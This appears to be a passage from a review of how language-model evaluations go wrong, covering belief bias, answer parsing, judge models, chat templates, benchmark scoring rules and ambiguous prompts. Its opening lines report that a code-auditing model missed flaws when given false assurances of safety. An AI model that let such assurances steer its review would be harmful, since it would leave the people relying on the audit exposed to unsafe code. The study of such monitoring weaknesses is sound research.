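Showing the auditor the refuted claims raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs. An instruction to treat assurances as unverified worked well at first, but the gain shrank on new functions and was no longer significant.

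In the hospital results, Qwen3-8B responded more to signs of danger, while in the code results, most auditors were more easily misled by signs of safety. A general bias towards alarm or reassurance can't explain both. One likely reason for the difference is that an auditor can look for the missing check, whereas the hospital model has only the measurements it receives.

### Information that should carry no weight

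When a model has to judge only whether a conclusion follows from the premises, it should give no weight to whether the conclusion is true. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on six sets of reasoning problems. The models were told to ignore factual truth, but their accuracy on valid arguments averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with what they had learned and 58% when it conflicted.

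This comparison shows how much plausibility affected the answers, but without the invalid arguments it can't show whether validity affected them more. In four of the six sets, the researchers also relied on the models' own judgements of which conclusions were true, so the groups were sometimes very uneven.

Joishy and colleagues halved the gap, from 14 points to 7, by first asking the model whether the conclusion was true and then, in a second message, whether it followed from the premises. Asking both questions in one message had no benefit. If these models mainly tended to repeat their last answer, the first question should have widened the gap, because saying "no" to a false conclusion would have led to another "no" when the argument was valid. Judging the conclusion's truth in a separate message seems to have reduced the influence of that irrelevant judgement on the second answer.

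### How one model can accept too much and too little

Over-acceptance and resistance can come from the same failure. For example, a model might multiply the odds by 4 whenever it receives supporting evidence, whether weak or strong. Suppose it starts with a 5% chance that a squirrel caused the power cut. The correct probabilities below assume a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for a neighbour's rumour and the earlier ratio of 18 for fresh tooth marks.

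| Evidence (illustrative) | Correct probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's rumour | 7% | 17% |
| Fresh tooth marks | 49% | 17% |

The model would look gullible if tested only with weak evidence, such as rumours, and stubborn if tested only with strong evidence, such as tooth marks. Telling these possibilities apart requires both weak and strong evidence on each side, so a crossed test needs eight cells instead of four.

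Real models can show both errors for other reasons. When Qwen3-32B estimated an expected count directly, it treated 64 old tosses as worth 24 when they were presented as a record and 128 when they were presented as a summary. Sixteen new tosses therefore had twice as much influence as they should have in the first case and about half as much in the second. Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* reports a poker test in which Llama-3.1-70B's estimates of an opponent's hand stayed slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the cards and betting implied together. It also reports severe base-rate neglect, meaning that the estimates failed to reflect how common different hands were to begin with.

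Timing may matter too, since DERELAB's confirmation bias appears after the model has answered. As Liu and Gao note, Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models readily accepted coherent outside evidence that contradicted what they knew, but also favoured evidence that agreed with them. These results conflict only if we assume that each model has one fixed level of trust in everything it reads. The coin tests give good reason to reject that assumption for direct answers, since rewriting the same tosses changed the weight models gave them severalfold.

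## Failures of scoring: right answers recorded as wrong, and wrong ones as right

Every result so far depends on a step that turns the model's text into a mark. An error in this step, or scoring failure, can make a model that used the evidence look as though it ignored it, or the reverse. A badly chosen measure can also mislead, as Imran and colleagues' first one did, but a scoring failure makes the individual marks wrong, whichever measure is then calculated from them.

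### From the output to the mark

Suppose testers tell the model that the electrician found fresh tooth marks on the cable, then ask whether a squirrel gnawed through it. The correct answer in the key is "yes". The model writes until it finishes or reaches an output limit, which testers set in tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). A program called a parser then searches the text for the answer. If the answer is free-form, another language model, called a judge, may compare it with the key instead. The outputs below are invented.

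| Source of the error | Output | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chat template | "Was the fuse intact? Who called the electrician?" | The model continues the list of questions instead of answering. |
| Output limit | "The marks are fresh, which suggests an animal. The fuse, on the other" | The text stops before the answer, and the tester counts it as wrong. |
| Parser | "Yes. The marks are fresh." | The parser accepts only the single word "Yes" and records "no". |
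| Hedged answer | "It's about even, perhaps slightly less likely than not." | The scorer allows only "yes" or "no" and records "no". |
| Judge model | "A squirrel gnawed through the cable." | The judge marks this wrong because squirrels rarely cause power cuts. |

These errors do the most harm when they affect some cells of a crossed test more than others. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in every cell but writes longer answers when the evidence conflicts with its prior belief. The output limit cuts off 5% of its answers in the agreeing cells and 30% in the conflicting ones, and the tester counts those as wrong. The model then scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 in the agreeing cells and 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 in the conflicting ones. By the earlier formulas, it has a hypothesis effect of 0.225 and an evidence effect of 0.485. If the limit had been high enough to cut off no answers, the model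 would have shown a hypothesis effect of zero and an evidence effect of 0.80.

A careful model would hedge mainly when the evidence supports the squirrel hypothesis, where the earlier Bayesian example gave a probability of 0.49. If the scorer records these hedges as "no", the model will seem to disregard the evidence in that condition. Asking for a probability, or allowing "unsure" as an answer, avoids this.

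### Chat templates

Developers train chat models on text with markers that show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. A chat template adds these markers to a prompt. Without them, a model may treat the question as the start of a document and continue it.

*Gaperon* (2025) reports that some tasks in LM-Evaluation-Harness, a widely used testing program, had no chat formatting, which could lower the scores of chat models. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) reports that the harness's chat format for one well-known exam starts the model's answer for it, which leaves no place for the separate reasoning section that Qwen 3 normally writes first.

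But adding the template doesn't always help. It lowered accuracy for all six models in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), and *Gaperon* found that some chat models did better without it on certain tasks. A tester therefore has to try both formats on a sample and report which one the test used.

### Finding the answer in the text

Scoring a multiple-choice answer only requires finding the letter the model chose. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested how well automatic methods do this for eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Four people read a total of 1,000 outputs and recorded the letter the model had chosen, or "no valid answer". The researchers compared these readings with three automatic methods. One searches the output for 18 patterns such as "Answer: B". Another ignores the written answer and takes the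 letter to which the model assigns the highest probability after "Answer:". The third, xFinder, is a language model trained to extract answers.

The table gives their agreement with the human readers as Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Free answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Required format |
|---|---|---|---|
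| Text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 |
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | not used | 94.1 |
| xFinder, larger version | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 |

All three methods work well when the prompt requires a fixed format, but that requirement can make the answers worse. On science and maths questions marked by xFinder, models scored 2.5 points higher when they could answer freely. A one-word answer, like those in Windisch's cancer-trial test, is easy to score but leaves no room for reasoning. Reasoning makes answers harder to extract, so a comparison of direct and reasoned answers partly reflects differences in how often the parser fails.

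xFinder's errors were not random. Some outputs argued for one option and then named another, which the human readers marked as invalid. The researchers made 1,000 outputs of this kind, and the larger xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them. It also tended to answer the questions itself. For one set of school science questions, the researchers wrote outputs that didn't choose any option. With one version of these, xFinder still returned a letter 68% of the time, and 82% of those letters were the correct answers to the questions. In a crossed test, an extractor like this would replace missing answers with its own parametric knowledge, and the tester would conclude that the tested model had relied on what it learned in training.

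### The same outputs under two scoring rules

FLARE is the set of financial tasks behind two published benchmarks, PIXIU and FinBen. In *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*, Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026) re-examined how FLARE turns outputs into scores. They ran six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on five of FLARE's tasks, with and without a chat template, and with output limits from 16 to 128 tokens. This gave 204 combinations and 364,260 outputs.

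In one task, Financial PhraseBank, the model classifies a statement as positive, negative or neutral. FLARE's rule checks the options in a fixed order and returns the first that appears anywhere in the output. LM-Evaluation-Harness, on which FLARE's code is based, returns the option that appears earliest in the output. Given "Neutral, with nothing clearly positive or negative", FLARE's rule records "positive" and the harness records "neutral". The table gives the accuracy of five models under both rules, including a larger one that the researchers added for this comparison.

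| Model | FLARE's rule | Harness's rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| EuroLLM-9B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Scores for identical outputs differ by as much as 0.42 depending on the scoring rule. Always giving the most common label would score 0.59. Four of the seven models in the full comparison scored below that under FLARE's rule and above it under the harness's rule. The study doesn't show whether the higher scores are more accurate, because it compares the rules with each other and not with human readers.

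Cao and colleagues propose a simple warning sign, the ambiguity rate, which is the share of outputs that mention two or more options. Take any two rules that always return an option mentioned in the output, and return nothing only when there is none. They must agree on every output that mentions just one option, so:

difference in accuracy between the rules ≤ ambiguity rate

For Qwen2.5-7B on PhraseBank, the ambiguity rate was zero, so its score didn't change. But the rate is also zero if a model never mentions any option, so the tester needs to know the coverage too, which is the share of outputs that contain an option.

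Many ambiguous outputs restated the question. If a prompt asks whether a share price will rise or fall, a model may begin by repeating those words, and the parser records "rise" from the restated question. Of 4,077 outputs that the researchers flagged as restatements, about a quarter never named an option elsewhere. In the rest, FLARE's rule recorded a different option from the model's own answer 72% of the time. On the share-price task, every restatement counted as "rise". In a crossed test, this error would record the same answer whichever way the evidence pointed, so the model would appear to ignore the evidence.

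A scoring rule can also give credit for missing answers. On a task about credit risk, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B didn't name an option in any of its 200 outputs. A rule that counts missing answers as wrong gives it 0. FLARE's rule for this task filled in "good", the more common label, for 199 of the outputs, and the model scored 0.66. On a task about news headlines, the code instead discarded a stated answer. It counts only an output of exactly "Yes" as yes, so when one model wrote "Yes" twice, with blank lines between, the code recorded "No". Nine of the 34 published scores for this task equal, to four decimal places, the score the code gives when no output is exactly "Yes".

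Output limits explained less of the problem. With a 128-token limit, the parser found no option in 1,296 outputs, and only 118 of these ended in an unfinished reasoning section. Cao and colleagues conclude that truncation accounts for at most a tenth of the missing answers. This estimate may be too low, since a model without a reasoning section can also reach the limit before it answers. Chat templates didn't solve the problem either, because the score could still change with the scoring rule in 13 of the 18 combinations that used one.

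These are small models, and larger ones probably follow formats more reliably. But the errors in the code don't depend on model size, so the code could still mark a stronger model's right answer wrong because of one stray word.

### Judges that know a different answer

A judge model can score free-form answers that no parser could match, but it may make mistakes when the evidence in a test conflicts with prior belief. The right answer is then often false or unlikely in the real world, and the judge learned many of the same facts in training as the model it marks. To accept the answer, the judge has to follow the answer key over its own parametric knowledge, which requires much the same ability that the test measures.

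In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. Each question had its original reference answer and a false replacement. For example, one false reference named Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge received one of the two references and marked a sentence that matched either the original or the replacement. This gives four combinations of reference and sentence, and the right mark depends only on whether the two match.

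With the original references, most judges were right over 90% of the time. The table covers the two cells with false references, for science questions where the researchers replaced the original reference with a random answer of the same type. A judge that made no errors would score 100% in both cells.

| Judge | Accepts the sentence that matches the false reference | Rejects the sentence with the original answer |
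|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that judges disregard the reference because they rely too much on parametric knowledge. GPT-4o's results suggest a slightly different explanation. It rejected 85.5% of the original answers, which it would have accepted if it had ignored the false reference. It seems to have required an answer to agree with both the reference and what it had learned, and almost no answer can do both when the reference is false. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B made the error the researchers describe when it accepted a quarter of the original answers even though they contradicted the reference.

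The researchers also used each judge's own wrong answers as references, and the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The judges could therefore follow the marking procedure when it didn't conflict with their knowledge. Changing the prompt helped only partly. On the science questions in the table, the false references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 48.7 points overall. Telling it to use only the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points, but asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. When the replacement answers were more plausible, the loss was 22.0 points, and step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 17.8.

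Some of the random replacements were absurd, so a judge could reasonably suspect a mistake in the answer key. Stronger judges may have little trouble with this task, since GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets. But if GPT-4o were the judge and marked answers as it did here, a model that followed implausible evidence perfectly would score 14%, and the tester would wrongly report that it almost always resists counter-evidence.

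### Judges and their rubrics

Testers often give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for applying them, to make its marks more consistent. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how well judges' overall verdicts followed from their own marks on such a list. The judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted this formula, along with a version that allowed curves and interactions:

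overall verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + error

If the verdict followed from the five marks, the error term would be small. It accounted for 26% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. When DeepSeek-R1-32B didn't reason first, the figure was around 90%.

Some of that unexplained variation may be legitimate. Under the rubric, judges had to consider how much each criterion should count for the subject, so a judge could properly use different weights for a poem and a proof. One formula for all questions can't capture that. The marks on the separate criteria are harder to defend, because the correlations between most pairs of them were above 0.93. If a judge's marks for "correct answer" and "good use of evidence" nearly always rise and fall together, the evidence mark adds almost no information.

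The judge's verdict also has to be parsed from text. When Feuer and colleagues couldn't extract a verdict, they recorded "no preference", so this step had the same problem with default labels.

### Why a grounded-looking answer may not depend on the evidence

In some studies, a judge rates whether an answer is grounded, meaning its reasoning draws on the supplied text. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, had three open models estimate whether AI could halve the time needed for each of 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. The models received news articles and research abstracts about what AI can do, plus survey data on working conditions. Prometheus 7B, a model built for judging, gave their reasoning average groundedness scores of 4.16 to 4.57 out of 5. The researchers take these scores as confirmation that models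 can override their priors when they have to use evidence.

The ratings can't establish that, because the judge read only one version of each answer. For example, a model could answer the power-cut question with "The electrician found the fuse intact, but fuses can fail without visible damage, so a fuse probably blew." This answer cites the evidence accurately and draws on it. But the same model might also have answered "a fuse blew" if the electrician had found the fuse burnt through, or if the prompt had left her out. Groundedness describes only how an answer relates to the text the judge read, so it can't show what the model would have answered with different text.

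Mouchel and colleagues also ran the models without the added material, and some labels changed. Five annotators, all authors or members of their research group, compared the two labels in 200 of those cases without knowing which had been produced with the added material. Their majority vote favoured the label produced with it in 70.1% of cases and the other label in 24.3%. This result supports the paper's argument better than the groundedness ratings do. However, the added material included data on working conditions as well as articles, so the articles may not have caused every change. A stronger test would keep the task and working conditions fixed, replace articles about AI succeeding at the task with articles about it failing, and count how many labels changed.

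### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A correct answer can also come from a faulty method. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, tried to score answers and methods separately. A model attempted 160 puzzles from ConceptARC three times each. These puzzles show a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. A judge read only the model's reasoning and scored whether the model had understood the concept. In 38% of the 480 evaluations, the model either reached the right answer through reasoning judged to be flawed or got the answer wrong despite being judged to understand the concept.

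The 38% includes any mistakes by the judge. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, tried model judges on the same family of puzzles and found they weren't good enough, so people marked the answers, with at least two agreeing on each mark. About 28% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept. For example, in a puzzle about extracting an object, o3's rule was to find the colour missing from the first row and first column, which worked on the examples but did not involve objects.

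Adding the cases where the rule was right and the grid wrong gives a total mismatch of 23% for o3, 24% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are well below 38%, but the solvers and marking criteria differed, so the judge may not have caused the gap. Both studies still suggest that an accuracy score alone is a poor guide to understanding. Memory could explain some of the correct answers. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, and *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) points out that recent models may have trained on it.

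The mark for a correct grid accurately scores the grid, and misleads only when a tester treats it as a measure of understanding. Crossed tests reduce this risk without a judge, because a shortcut that works with supporting evidence will often fail with the matched counter-evidence.

### Checks on the marks

The easiest check is to report the share of valid answers in each cell, because an overall rate of 90% could hide a rate of 70% in one cell, as in the example of the output limit. The tester can also calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. Suppose 80% of outputs with supporting evidence are "yes" and 10% are unreadable, while 20% of those with counter-evidence are "yes" and 20% are unreadable. Depending on what the unreadable outputs meant, the evidence effect lies anywhere between 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 and 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

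Running a second parser on the saved outputs takes almost no work. It should follow a different rule, such as taking the last valid answer instead of the first. Mondorf and colleagues do this for grids, accept either spaces or commas between the entries, and try another format if they find no grid. Some models' scores rose when Beger and colleagues accepted grids in formats other than the one requested. If two sensible parsers give scores that differ by more than the effect under study, the result isn't ready to interpret.

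People should then re-mark a random sample from each cell, plus every output on which the parsers disagreed. They should record the answer each output gives without being told the answer key, the model or the cell, so that their expectations can't influence the reading. With 50 random outputs per cell, an error that affects 10% of the cell's outputs will almost certainly appear in the sample at least once. An error that affects 2% has a 36% chance of not appearing at all.

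A judge that only extracts an answer can also be blinded. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), the judge received the model's reasoning and the list of possible letters, but not the question or the correct answer, so it had little chance to solve the problem itself. The researchers also checked its readings against a second judge's.

Agreement between two judges is reassuring only if they don't make the same errors. In Lee and colleagues' science questions, GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that matched a false reference and Qwen3-30B rejected 85%, so both must have wrongly rejected at least 71% of them. A tester can catch this by giving each judge some answers that match the key but are false in the real world, and checking that it accepts them.

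## Failures of interpretation, and how to separate them from failures of reasoning

An interpretation failure occurs when a model answers a different question from the one the tester intended, but a reasonable reader could have understood the prompt the same way. The score can still correctly record what the model answered. An error is a reasoning failure if the model misused the evidence and the tester has ruled out scoring and interpretation failures.

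### Prompts with more than one reasonable reading

The power-cut test could go wrong in this way at several points.

| Wording of the prompt | What the tester meant | Another reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it true that a squirrel cut the power?" | Does the electrician's finding support this? | Is this what probably happened? |
| "If a squirrel cut the power, is the cable damaged?" | Accept the squirrel for now and say what follows. | First decide whether a squirrel did it. |
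| "The electrician says there are fresh tooth marks." | There are fresh tooth marks. | Someone says so and may be wrong. |
| "Explain how a squirrel cut the power." | Judge whether it did. | Make the best case that it did. |

With the invented numbers from earlier, tooth marks raise the probability of the squirrel explanation to about 49%. The right answer is therefore "yes" if the question is whether the finding supports that explanation, but "no" if the question is whether a squirrel probably did it. In the other three cells of the test, both questions have the same answer. Misreading the question therefore changes the answer only when evidence supports an implausible hypothesis, which is also where testers look for resistance to evidence.

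Reading the evidence as a report has a similar effect. Suppose the electrician has a one in five chance of being wrong about the marks. She then reports marks with probability 0.74 if a squirrel did it and 0.23 if something else did. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 3.2, and the probability of the squirrel explanation rises from 5% to only about 14%. A tester who meant the marks as a fact would conclude that the model gave them too little weight.

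When a prompt tells a model to defend a hypothesis, a good argument shows only that the model followed the instruction. A tester who mistakes that argument for the model's own verdict will wrongly conclude that the model accepts any hypothesis. Testers can avoid this by asking for the argument and the verdict separately.

Some models confuse what a text states with what is plausible, even when the question is clear. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about sentences, with and without a simultaneous second task. With the second task, models often answered "no" when asked whether an implausible sentence had expressed its implausible meaning. The second task reduced accuracy more for implausible sentences than for plausible ones. Ambiguous wording can't easily explain why the second task made the confusion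 worse.

### A valid inference that people withdraw

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a similar result in people is an error. Byrne (1989), in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, introduced the suppression task. Wilie and colleagues later modeled Belief-R, their dataset that includes the student and the library, on this task. *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) describes the procedure. One group read two premises, that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish and that she has one.

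The participants had to choose what necessarily followed if the premises were true: that she will study late, that she won't, or that she may or may not. In this group, 96% chose "she will". This inference is modus ponens, which concludes "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Another group also read that she will study late if the library stays open, and only 38% drew the same conclusion, according to Cariani and Rips in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*.

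In classical logic, an extra premise can never make a valid argument invalid, so the second group seems to have made a mistake. A sentence of the same form about having a textbook to read has almost no effect on how many people draw the conclusion, so the extra sentence was not simply distracting. Byrne argued that people's willingness to make the inference depends on its content as well as its logical form. *Counterexamples and the suppression of inferences* (Byrne, Espino and Santamaria, 1999) tested rival explanations of the effect and defended one based on counterexamples, in which the library sentence brings to mind a case where she has an essay but can't study there.

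The main reply is that people read the first premise as a rule with exceptions. Stenning and van Lambalgen (2005), in *Semantic Interpretation as Computation in Nonmonotonic Logic*, treat it as "if she has an essay to finish and nothing abnormal happens, she will study late". The library sentence raises one possible abnormality, that the library is closed, and no premise rules it out. "She may or may not" is then the right answer. They also argue that people interpret the premises in different ways, which would explain why the group split.

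Cariani and Rips support a related view with an example about Alicia, who gets wet if it rains. In one of their experiments, 92% of answers accepted that she got wet when the premises gave the rule and said that it was raining. Adding only that she might have remembered her umbrella reduced this to 56%. In another experiment, the extra premise was that she didn't get wet if she remembered her umbrella, and about 90% of answers accepted that she had either remembered it or got wet. People were still using the rule, but with an exception added, and they drew the conclusion that still followed. The experiments were small, with 31 people in one and 16 in the other, but they agree with an earlier result by Byrne, in which everyone accepted the original conclusion when the premises also stated that the additional condition was met.

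Both sides agree that people use what they know about libraries and umbrellas, but they disagree about whether this knowledge stops them from drawing a valid inference or changes how they interpret the premises. A tester has to settle whether the rule allows exceptions before marking any answer, and Byrne's result shows that the word "necessarily" isn't enough to do this.

### The answer key in Belief-R

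Wilie and colleagues kept the wording of the original task, so their prompts ask what "necessarily" follows if the premises are true. But their answer key gives "she may or may not" as the right answer to the library item. A model that reads every rule as having no exceptions will lose marks for following the instruction literally.

The main score in Belief-R averages two accuracies, one for the 1,074 items where the model should withdraw its conclusion and one for the 670 where it should keep it. A perfectly logical model that used the strict reading would score 0% on the first set and 100% on the second, an average of 50%. A model that always answered "may or may not" would also average 50%. The best models in the study scored about 50%.

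Most of the smaller models got almost none of the first set right, as the strict reading predicts. But a model that ignored the third premise would have done the same, so the result doesn't show that these models were reasoning strictly. Neither explanation fits the larger models that withdrew too many conclusions.

Five people labelled each item, and the researchers kept only the items on which at least four agreed. This removed about 35% of the items and raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.573 to 0.697, where 1 is perfect. The remaining labels are more consistent, but the reading that most people rejected may still be reasonable. People labelled only half of the items. The other half use the backward inference from "she won't study late" to "she has no essay to finish", and the researchers derived the labels for these from the first half. Cariani and Rips report that between 41%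 and 81% of people accept that inference even without an extra premise, so we can't assume that people would have given the derived labels.

People often disagree with the answer keys of other tests too. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine published tests and found that their answers matched the keys 69.7% of the time on average. The answers matched 73% of the time on questions about worlds that break the ordinary rules. These questions resemble the conflicting cells of a crossed test.

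A clearer version of the library item would state the exception: "If she has an essay to finish and the library is open, she will study late." If the prompt then mentions only the essay, "she may or may not" is right on either reading. Adding that she studies late "only if the library is open" wouldn't work, because together with the original rule and the essay, it strictly implies that she will study late and that the library is open.

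*DeltaLogic* (2026) avoids the dispute because each of its small edits to a logic problem has a fixed effect on the right answer. Models still failed to revise some answers correctly. Sadhu and colleagues also state the exceptions in their invented categories explicitly, so ambiguity about exceptions can't explain all the recorded failures of revision.

### What a conditional prompt asks for

Given "If A, then B", a model can be asked to suppose A and judge B, or to judge the whole sentence. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (Orth, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested whether models treat these as different questions, using 144 conditionals set in 12 everyday situations. In some, the first part supports the second, as when Nicole will get sunburned if she sunbathes. In others, the first part counts against the second. In the rest, it is irrelevant, as in "If Nicole knows what a computer is, then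 she will get sunburned."

Four open models rated each conditional from 0 to 100 in three ways. In one, they were told to suppose the first part was true and rate how probable the second part was. In the other two, they rated the probability or the acceptability of the full sentence. The table shows how the ratings of full sentences depended on the answers to the "suppose" question, and how much a supporting connection between the two parts added.

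| Model, with a plain prompt | Change in rating per 10 points of conditional probability (irrelevant sentences) | Extra rating for a supporting connection, compared with an irrelevant one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 points | 30 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.5 points | 1 point |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.8 points | 26 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.1 points | 30 points |

Three of the models rated conditionals much higher when the if-clause supported the then-clause, even after the analysis controlled for probability. People do this too, so a low rating for a conditional without that support isn't an error. Llama 3.1 70B judged full sentences almost entirely by probability, but its extra rating for a supporting connection rose from 1 point to 19 when the prompt included three examples and to 31 when the model reasoned step by step.

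To measure how tooth marks change the probability that a squirrel damaged the cable, a tester should therefore write "Suppose the cable has fresh tooth marks" and ask how likely it is that a squirrel did it. Asking how acceptable the sentence "If there are tooth marks, a squirrel did it" is would partly measure whether the marks and the squirrel seem connected. A model could rate that sentence as highly acceptable and still give the squirrel a low probability.

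Some models also read "if" as "if and only if". *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this for eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Suppose a prompt states that a cable has tooth marks if a squirrel gnawed it, and that the cable has tooth marks. A model that reads "if" this way will conclude that a squirrel gnawed the cable. An answer key based on formal logic would count that as a fallacy, although people often read conditionals the same way. But these models did so even with sentences such as "If you're hungry, there's soup on the stove", where the soup is there either way. They therefore seem to apply the reading regardless of context, which weakens the argument that they were interpreting "if" as a person would.

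The answer key may also use a poor definition of "if". In introductory logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false or B is true. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that almost all specialists reject this as an account of ordinary English, yet some tests still use it. Suppose a fair coin has a 10% chance of being flipped. Under the textbook definition, the probability that "if someone flips it, it will land heads" is true is 1 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95. Most people would answer 0.50, and a model that gave the same answer would be marked wrong.

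### A claim judged alone or inside an answer

The material around a claim can also change which question a model answers. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether claims were supported, refuted or impossible to settle from the information given. The 1,738 claims came from chatbot answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The models saw each claim alone, with a reference date, or with the date plus the original question and the chatbot's full answer. The researchers crossed these three levels of context with four levels of evidence: none, the deciding passage, a longer extract from the same page, and extracts from up to ten pages.

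They scored the models with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three labels equal weight. The table shows how much the deciding passage raised that score compared with no evidence. The date was present in both columns.

| Model | Gain from the passage, claim without its context | Gain from the passage, with question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.23 | 0.03 |
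| LLM-jp-4 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The passage helped the four small open models far less when the prompt also included the question and answer. With the passage present, adding the question and answer raised the share of claims that LLM-jp-4 labelled "supported" from 54% to 93%. Niwa and colleagues suggest that these models treated the surrounding answer as evidence for the claim.

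The models may instead have been judging whether the chatbot's answer supported the claim, which it nearly always did because the researchers had extracted the claims from those answers. Changing the label to "supported by the web passage" would help to test this. Either way, the prompt told the models to judge only the claim and to use the context only to work out what the claim referred to. The two commercial models lost much less under the same instruction. The open models' reading was understandable but not reasonable given the prompt, so these errors shouldn't be excused as interpretation failures.

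The date can legitimately affect a model's response, because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time. Stating the date changed scores by up to 0.063, and the effect was statistically significant in three of the six models.

### Competence, performance and the danger of excuses

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit escaped" is grammatical, but most people struggle to follow it because their working memory is limited. Their failure is weak evidence that they don't know the grammar. Similarly, a model may be able to weigh evidence and still fail a test because the prompt was unclear or the task had extra demands.

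Whether this distinction applies to language models is disputed. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that their design doesn't suggest a human-like distinction, because there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how they handle such sentences. That may be right for grammar, but it is less convincing for reasoning, because written reasoning greatly improved one model's accuracy in Bertolazzi and colleagues' test, and the dual-task study found that models performed worse when given an extra task.

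People can also use the distinction to excuse any wrong answer, because every wrong answer would be correct under some other reading of the question. If a model answers that a squirrel did it when the cable is unmarked, someone could argue that the model read "unmarked" as "not labelled by the electrician". A misreading should count as an interpretation failure only if people given the same prompt sometimes read it that way, the reading also predicts the model's answers to other items, and a prompt that rules it out removes the error.

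*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) shows how to test such predictions. In an n-back task, the test taker gets letters one at a time and compares each with the letter *n* places earlier. The researchers gave models instructions for one version of the task and measured the probability the models assigned to answers that would fit the 1-back, 2-back and 3-back versions. One weak model's results showed that it hadn't understood which task to do, so its low score wasn't evidence of poor memory. But the instructions were clear enough for better models, so the misunderstanding was still the model's failure. A tester can do the same with a crossed test by writing a separate answer key for each reading and checking which key fits a model's answers across all the cells.

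### Checking a recorded failure

The following checks separate most of the possible causes. The tester should choose the new wordings and the rule for counting a failure before seeing any results.

1. Re-mark the output by hand, as for any suspected scoring failure. If the parser or judge made the mistake, the failure ends here.
2. Ask the model to restate the question in a fresh conversation. A restatement such as "You want to know what probably caused the power cut" suggests a rival reading. It is only a clue, because the model may not have used that reading when it answered.
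3. Reword the prompt to exclude the rival reading. For example, the tester could write "Treat the tooth marks as established. Do they make the squirrel explanation more likely?" If the error disappears, the original wording probably contributed to it. Holliday and colleagues tried this with a common fallacy and replaced "infer" with five alternatives, such as "deduce" and "logically conclude". The results hardly changed, so the choice of that word didn't explain the errors.
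4. Test each premise alone. The model should be able to report what the electrician found, and should rate fresh tooth marks as more likely if a squirrel gnawed the cable. If it doesn't, it may lack a fact that the inference requires. If it gets every premise right and the conclusion wrong, the fault probably lies in combining them.
5. Swap the evidence. The tester replaces the tooth marks with an unmarked cable and keeps the clear wording. An answer that stays the same in both versions, when it should change, is good evidence of a reasoning failure. Removing the evidence is a weaker check, for the reason Srikanth and Rudinger gave.
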